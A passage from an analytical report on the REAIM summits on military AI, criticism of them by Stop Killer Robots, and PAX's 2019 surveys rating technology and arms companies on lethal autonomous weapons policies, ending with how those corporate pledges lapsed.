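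### The campaign's objections

The criticisms below come from the international Stop Killer Robots campaign, not from PAX. Gizmodo reported that rights groups dismissed the results of the first summit as "feeble".

The campaign's first objection is that the texts are not binding. Before the A Coruña summit, Stop Killer Robots (2026) pointed out that neither of the earlier documents contained binding rules or even recommended new legal safeguards. Elizabeth Minor, its head of policy, said that "unenforceable guidelines" were not enough. The third document is not binding either.

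Stop Killer Robots also complains that the summits never established what "responsible" means. Its *Will REAIM live up to its…aims?* (2024) argued that states should say whether current practice is acceptable and by what criteria. The campaign mentioned Israel's use of a system that suggested human targets in Gaza, and saw little point in the discussions if states could not address such cases.

The later texts do little to answer this objection. Suppose an officer has twenty seconds to check a target that software has proposed, as some military personnel reported about Lavender. A critic can say that the machine has replaced human judgement, which the A Coruña text advises against. The army can answer that a brief check was appropriate given the operational context, which the same paragraph tells states to take into account. The signatories set no minimum time for the check, no required level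 of knowledge about the target and no procedure for settling the disagreement. Audit trails would help an investigator find out what the officer did, but the investigator would still need a standard for judging it.

The documents also contain no prohibitions. Stop Killer Robots rejects all military technology that treats people as mere data to be acted on with lethal force, a position close to PAX's proposed ban on weapons that target people. After the first summit, D66 member of parliament Hammelburg asked the ministers why they had not sought a political commitment to ban fully autonomous weapons. They replied that they had chosen a broad and inclusive approach, meant to contribute to stronger regulation eventually (Hammelburg, Hoekstra and Ollongren, 2023, *Vragen van het lid Hammelburg (D66) aan de Ministers van Buitenlandse Zaken*).

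The campaign noted that the Seoul summit included an exhibition of military AI and that companies developing AI-based weapons took part. It argued that these companies have an interest in armies using more of the technology. The Seoul text stresses that work on responsible AI should not hamper research and innovation, and Knapen's 2021 letter shows that Dutch business interests were part of the plan from early on. None of this proves that companies weakened the documents. Governments could want the same freedom for their own armies, and the ministers had a practical reason to invite companies because civilian firms develop most of the technology.

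The campaign's last objection, made in 2024, was that states "should not get distracted" by such initiatives while talks at the CCW were making little progress. It wanted the UN General Assembly, where a small minority cannot block a decision, to order negotiations on a treaty. SIPRI records that policymakers have given the wider subject of military AI more attention since 2023. But states can work on both the wider subject and new rules, and some do. Seven countries proposed negotiating new rules at the CCW in November 2026, and four of them (Austria, Belgium, Ireland and Panama) had also endorsed the voluntary A Coruña document. The other three, Brazil, Mexico and New Zealand, are not on the list of endorsing states.

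### The government's defence

The government's best argument is that a treaty on autonomous weapons would miss much of what armies do with AI. The ministers explained in 2023 that REAIM also covers data analysis, reconnaissance and decision support. Lavender, the campaign's own example from Gaza, supports this argument because such a treaty might not cover it. If the most worrying uses of AI include systems of this kind, states need somewhere to discuss them, and the CCW expert group has a narrower mandate than REAIM.

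The government can also point to the participation of the United States and China, which both endorsed the first document. A demand for binding rules in 2023 might well have kept both away, and the ministers doubted that a treaty on autonomous weapons could be effective without the major military powers. They regard the discussions on military AI and on autonomous weapons as "separate and complementary", so a state can support voluntary guidance at REAIM and a prohibition at the CCW without contradicting itself.

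REAIM also led to work at the UN. In 2024 the Netherlands and South Korea proposed General Assembly resolution 79/239 on military AI. States adopted it by a large majority, affirming that international law applies throughout the life cycle of military AI and asking the Secretary-General for a report, which appeared in June 2025. Under a second resolution, 80/58, states held informal talks in Geneva on 15–17 June 2026. The resolutions brought the subject to countries that had not signed the summit documents, but they did not open treaty negotiations, which the campaign wanted states to start in the General Assembly.

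The other lasting product is the Global Commission on REAIM (GC REAIM), an independent group of experts and public figures that the Dutch foreign ministry set up in 2023. It published its report, *Responsible by Design*, in September 2025, and Prime Minister Schoof presented it to the UN General Assembly.

### What happened to the commission's advice

At the A Coruña summit, Dutch defence minister Brekelmans said that REAIM was "alive, growing stronger, and here to stay" (*Toespraak minister Brekelmans bij Roundtable REAIM*, 2026). Attendance gives this claim some support, with 85 states present compared with 80 delegations in The Hague. The endorsements do not support it, since even the later Spanish list had only 45 signatory states, and for the first time neither the United States nor China was among them.

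RSIS attributes the decline partly to lost momentum after the summit was postponed from 2025, and to worsening relations between the United States and both China and Europe. It rejects the idea that the new UN talks had simply drawn states away, because the Netherlands and South Korea had started those talks themselves. RSIS still considers REAIM relevant without the United States and China, since middle powers founded it and can keep it going. That may be true, but it weakens the Dutch argument for voluntary texts. If avoiding binding rules was meant to keep Washington and Beijing involved, the approach had stopped working by 2026.

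According to a comparison by RSIS, the A Coruña text broadly adopted the three guiding principles in the commission's report but only two of its five main recommendations, those on grounding military AI in ethics and law and on national policies that guarantee human responsibility. The text omitted the proposed permanent forum for dialogue and central network of experts, probably because states were wary of paying for new institutions.

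The commission's remaining recommendation was for a legally binding agreement to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. RSIS found the omission unsurprising because every nuclear-armed state had voted against or abstained on a 2025 UN resolution about AI and nuclear risks. The summit only "took note" of the commission's report. heise online's *Artificial Intelligence* reports that commission member Denise Garcia has also called for binding rules on lethal autonomous weapons.

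It would be unfair to blame REAIM for the CCW's failure to agree on binding rules, because states had disagreed there for years before the first summit and the organisers never tasked REAIM with negotiating on autonomous weapons. But in their answers to Hammelburg, the ministers named REAIM among the ways the Netherlands was working towards agreements at the CCW, and there is little sign that it helped. The United States endorsed two REAIM documents but still opposed a firm negotiating mandate in November 2026. Russia, which was not invited to the first summit, also opposed one.

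## The surveys of technology and arms companies

Governments buy military AI, but companies and universities develop much of the technology. In 2019 and 2020 PAX made its case to them through a research project called Reprogramming War, which produced four reports: *State of AI* on governments, *Don't be evil?* on technology companies, *Slippery Slope* on arms producers and *Conflicted intelligence* on universities. PAX's *Lethal autonomous weapon systems and the tech sector* says the project was meant to raise awareness in the private sector and encourage policies that keep companies' work out of autonomous weapons.

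According to East-West Digital News' *AI arms race is starting, states and private companies should stop it*, PAX wrote in its report on governments that people still controlled existing weapon systems, but that keeping this control would require clear rules in international law. PAX wanted governments to ask how to prevent an AI arms race rather than how to win one.

PAX also looked at suppliers because armies increasingly depend on civilian technology. In Clingendael Spectator's *Don’t Be Evil*, PAX gives the example of the HoloLens, a headset that Microsoft designed for technicians, doctors and gamers. In 2018 Microsoft reportedly won a $480 million contract to supply 100,000 of them to the American military for training and combat. A company that never set out to make weapons may still contribute to them. PAX therefore wanted companies to set their limits in advance.

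Two protests in 2018 had shown that suppliers could change course quickly. Google employees objected to the company's work on Project Maven, which used AI to interpret drone video for the Pentagon, and Google let the contract lapse. In South Korea, scientists called for a boycott of the university KAIST after it started working with the arms producer Hanwha Systems on AI for weapons. KAIST then gave a public assurance that it would not develop autonomous weapons. Beck, Beenes and Kayser (2020) used the KAIST case in *Conflicted intelligence* to argue that researchers can help prevent such weapons.

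### Rating fifty technology companies

For *Don't be evil?*, PAX selected fifty companies from twelve countries, each working in at least one of six fields: big tech, hardware, AI software and system integration, pattern recognition, autonomous or swarming aircraft, and ground robots. Twenty were American, according to the list Gronlund (2019) compiled in *New Report* for the Future of Life Institute, which also campaigns against autonomous weapons. Because PAX picked companies for their relevance, its results are weak evidence about the technology sector as a whole.

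PAX asked each company about its current activities and its policy on lethal autonomous weapons. At least eleven replied, counting the answers that Gronlund and PAX report. PAX then combined the replies with public information and rated the companies on three criteria, which PAX's *Major Tech Companies may be putting world at risk from Killer Robots* lists as follows:

1. Is the company developing technology that could be relevant to lethal autonomous weapons?
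2. Does it work on relevant military projects?
3. Has it committed itself not to contribute to such weapons?

PAX rated a company "best practice" if it had made a clear commitment, whatever its other work, and of "high concern" if it had relevant technology and military projects but no commitment. Gronlund explains that the middle category covered both companies that did military work but told PAX they were not working on autonomous weapons and companies with no known military work that did not reply. IBM, which had built supercomputers for nuclear weapons research, therefore received the same rating as Apple, for which Gronlund lists no military project.

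Microsoft's rating illustrates how PAX applied the criteria. The company met the first criterion because it developed cloud computing and facial recognition. It met the second because it was supplying headsets to the army and competing for JEDI, a $10 billion contract for the Pentagon's cloud infrastructure. It failed the third because, although it had published general principles for AI in 2018, it did not tell PAX where it stood on autonomous weapons. PAX therefore rated it high concern. If Microsoft had answered that it was not working on such weapons, PAX would have rated it medium concern. A clear commitment would have earned it a best practice rating, even if it had continued to supply the headsets and compete for JEDI.

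PAX rated Amazon as high concern for similar reasons. Amazon competed with Microsoft for JEDI, sold recognition software to the police, and gave PAX no commitment. Its chief executive had said that the United States would be in trouble if big technology companies turned their backs on the Defense Department.

Google was one of seven companies that PAX rated "best practice". After the protest over Maven, it had promised not to design or deploy AI for weapons, or for other technologies whose main purpose is to injure people. Google told PAX that it had since set up a formal review procedure and carried out more than 100 reviews of projects, products and deals. RTÉ's *Leading tech companies may be putting world at risk of killer AI* reports that Google had also withdrawn from the competition for JEDI.

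### Fifty arms producers

Three months after *Don't be evil?*, its lead author, Frank Slijper of PAX, applied almost the same method to the arms industry in *Slippery Slope* (Slijper, 2019). He began with companies that both SIPRI and the trade publication Defense News ranked among the twenty largest arms producers. He then added lower-ranked companies active in unmanned or increasingly autonomous systems, and finally about a dozen smaller specialists.

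The questionnaire had two questions. The first was whether the company was researching, developing or producing lethal autonomous weapons or key components for them. The second was whether it had a policy to keep its work from contributing to such weapons and, if not, why not. Eleven companies responded, and eight of them answered the questions. Northrop Grumman was the only American company among the eight.

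| | Technology companies | Arms producers |
|---|---|---|
| Report | *Don't be evil?* (August 2019) | *Slippery Slope* (November 2019) |
| Companies rated | 50 | 50 |
| Best practice | 7 | 4 |
| Medium concern | 22 | 16 |
| High concern | 21 | 30 |
| Examples of best practice | Google, SoftBank, VisionLabs | Leonardo, Milrem, QinetiQ, Arquus |
| Examples of high concern | Amazon, Microsoft, Palantir | Lockheed Martin, Boeing, Elbit |

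The best answers were quite specific. The main board of QinetiQ, a British company, had approved a policy against developing any system that could fire a weapon without human intervention. Milrem, an Estonian maker of ground robots on which other companies mount weapons, said that it developed autonomy only for driving and that its vehicles could not select targets by themselves.

BAE Systems was vaguer, telling PAX that it supported its customers' view that there must be "human input" over the use of force. Slijper pointed out that "input" suggests a smaller role than "control". A year earlier, BAE had told a German organisation that humans must always be in charge of decisions to use lethal force. ST Engineering of Singapore denied working on such weapons but otherwise said only that it complied with the law and with treaties, which commits it to little because no treaty on autonomous weapons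 exists.

Slijper was most worried about loitering munitions, which circle over an area until they find a target. Many more countries and companies made them than ten years earlier, and some models were small and cheap. He thought they were very close to operating without meaningful human control.

### What a rating can show

The ratings measure a company's exposure to the problem and its stated policy, not how its weapons work. Slijper wrote that he drew no conclusions from the apparent level of autonomy in any product because much technical information is not public. A high-concern rating therefore does not show that a company builds autonomous weapons.

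PAX was less careful in its publicity. It asked why companies like Microsoft and Amazon were "not denying" that they were developing these weapons, which comes close to treating silence as an admission. When it released *Slippery Slope*, PAX went beyond what the survey could support by announcing that companies were developing killer robots despite assurances from some that they would not.

Silence is also weak evidence because companies may fail to reply for many reasons. The clearest case is CASC, a large Chinese arms producer. PAX's email to its only public address bounced, and its website had no contact form. PAX still rated it high concern, partly for having no clear policy, although CASC had probably never seen the questions. By contrast, Israel Aerospace Industries wrote that it would not take part, and Elbit referred PAX to its published information.

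Public descriptions of weapons are unreliable too. Slijper noted that arms companies had long used "autonomous" as a selling point but began to mention human control more often once the public debate started. The Polish manufacturer WB Group did both, describing its Warmate munition as a "fully autonomous solution" over which the operator has "full control".

A best-practice rating has similar limits. General Robotics, an Israeli company, makes an armed robot for counter-terrorist units, but it received the top rating because a person controls the robot remotely and the company wanted a human to make the final decision. That rating is reasonable if the subject is autonomy, though readers may be surprised that the company ranks above Apple. Leonardo is a harder case because it part-owns MBDA, whose British arm makes a version of the Brimstone missile that searches an assigned area for a set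 type of target. Slijper cites SIPRI's finding that this missile has no mode that keeps a human in the loop after launch. Leonardo could still defend the missile with the "wider loop" reasoning that PAX criticised in Dutch policy.

The questionnaire defined lethal autonomous weapons as systems that select and attack targets "without meaningful human control", but did not define that control, so a company that considered its own safeguards sufficient could honestly answer no. Northrop Grumman answered no in almost the same words as the question, while acknowledging that it had no specific policy.

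The second criterion also caused problems. It covers military projects, but the work Gronlund lists for the Chinese facial-recognition companies SenseTime and Yitu, both rated high concern, is for the police. Megvii, a competitor that also wanted to help the police analyse vehicles and people, was rated only medium concern.

PAX judged companies by what they said because, it argued, the same technology can serve harmless and harmful purposes, so outsiders need to know where a company draws the line. It also hoped that every public statement would strengthen the norm of human control. The method suits that purpose, because any company could improve its rating by adopting and publishing a policy. It is much less useful for identifying which companies were closest to building autonomous weapons.

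### What PAX asked companies to do

PAX gave both industries nearly the same advice. Companies should publicly promise not to contribute to lethal autonomous weapons and adopt a policy to carry out the promise. An ethics committee should assess each new project. Contracts, especially those with defence ministries, should forbid the use of the technology in such weapons. Employees should know what they are working on and be free to discuss their concerns. PAX also asked technology companies to assess the possible uses of everything they develop, and asked arms producers to build meaningful human control into the design of their weapons.

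Some companies already did some of this. VisionLabs, a Russian maker of recognition software, told PAX that its contracts prohibited military use and that it monitored what its partners built. A contractual ban goes further than a promise on a website because it also binds the customer.

PAX wanted legislation as well as these measures. Slijper wrote that states should take the lead with a ban, since an arms race would otherwise push less responsible companies to remove humans from the decision. Some in industry agreed. The German industry federation BDI had called for a binding ban on systems in which a machine makes the final decision to use a weapon against humans. The head of the British drone company Animal Dynamics thought that halting the development of autonomy was futile but that legislation against its harmful uses was urgent. The founder of SparkCognition, an American AI company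 of high concern, however, believed that restrictions would stifle innovation.

For a Dutch organisation, PAX paid little attention to Dutch suppliers. Neither list of fifty companies includes one with headquarters in the Netherlands, though Slijper lists the aircraft maker Airbus under the European Union rather than a single country. Beck and colleagues took their detailed university cases from Australia, the United States and Britain. The closest link to the Dutch armed forces is in *Slippery Slope*, which cites the German manufacturer Rheinmetall as saying that the Netherlands intended to buy a couple of its Mission Master ground robots to work out how to use them. Rheinmetall sold armed versions and was reportedly trying to make the vehicle more autonomous, but it was not among the companies that answered PAX's questions. As a customer, the Dutch defence ministry could have asked for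 those answers and used the surveys to set a condition for such purchases, but PAX addressed its recommendations to the sellers.

### The pledges after 2019

The ratings describe companies as they were in 2019. PAX lists no later company survey among its publications on autonomous weapons, and several of the commitments it praised have since lapsed or lost their force.

In February 2025 Google removed from its AI principles the promise on weapons that had earned it the best-practice rating. Google's leaders argued that democracies should lead the development of AI and that companies and governments with shared values should work together to support national security. By PAX's old criteria, Google would lose its top rating unless it made a new commitment, and would fall to medium or high concern depending on how it answered the questionnaire.

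The difference between Google and its competitors had already narrowed. The Pentagon cancelled JEDI in 2021 and the following year divided the successor contract among Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle. PAX had rated the last three "high concern". Google could take part without breaking its pledge, because cloud computing is not a technology whose main purpose is to injure people. In practice, the pledge therefore restricted Google less than its best-in-survey rating from PAX suggested.

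The Japanese company SoftBank told PAX that it had no weapons business and no intention of developing military technology. PAX noted that SoftBank owned the robot maker Boston Dynamics. SoftBank's answer did not bind Hyundai, which bought control of Boston Dynamics in 2021 and had made no such statement to PAX.

Google's promise had some value. It lasted more than six years, and employees had secured it within months of learning about Maven, far faster than diplomats in Geneva have moved. But a company can withdraw a voluntary commitment on its own, and it has more reason to do so when its competitors are winning military contracts. Klare (2019) had warned in *Few Tech Firms Limit Autonomous Weapons* that such differences between companies could leave the development of these weapons unregulated.

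Governments can also put pressure on companies that keep limits on the use of their technology, as the American government did when it blacklisted Anthropic. In 2019 PAX had advised companies to write such limits into their contracts with defence ministries, which is roughly what Anthropic did. That advice works only if the ministry accepts the restriction or the company can afford to lose the customer.
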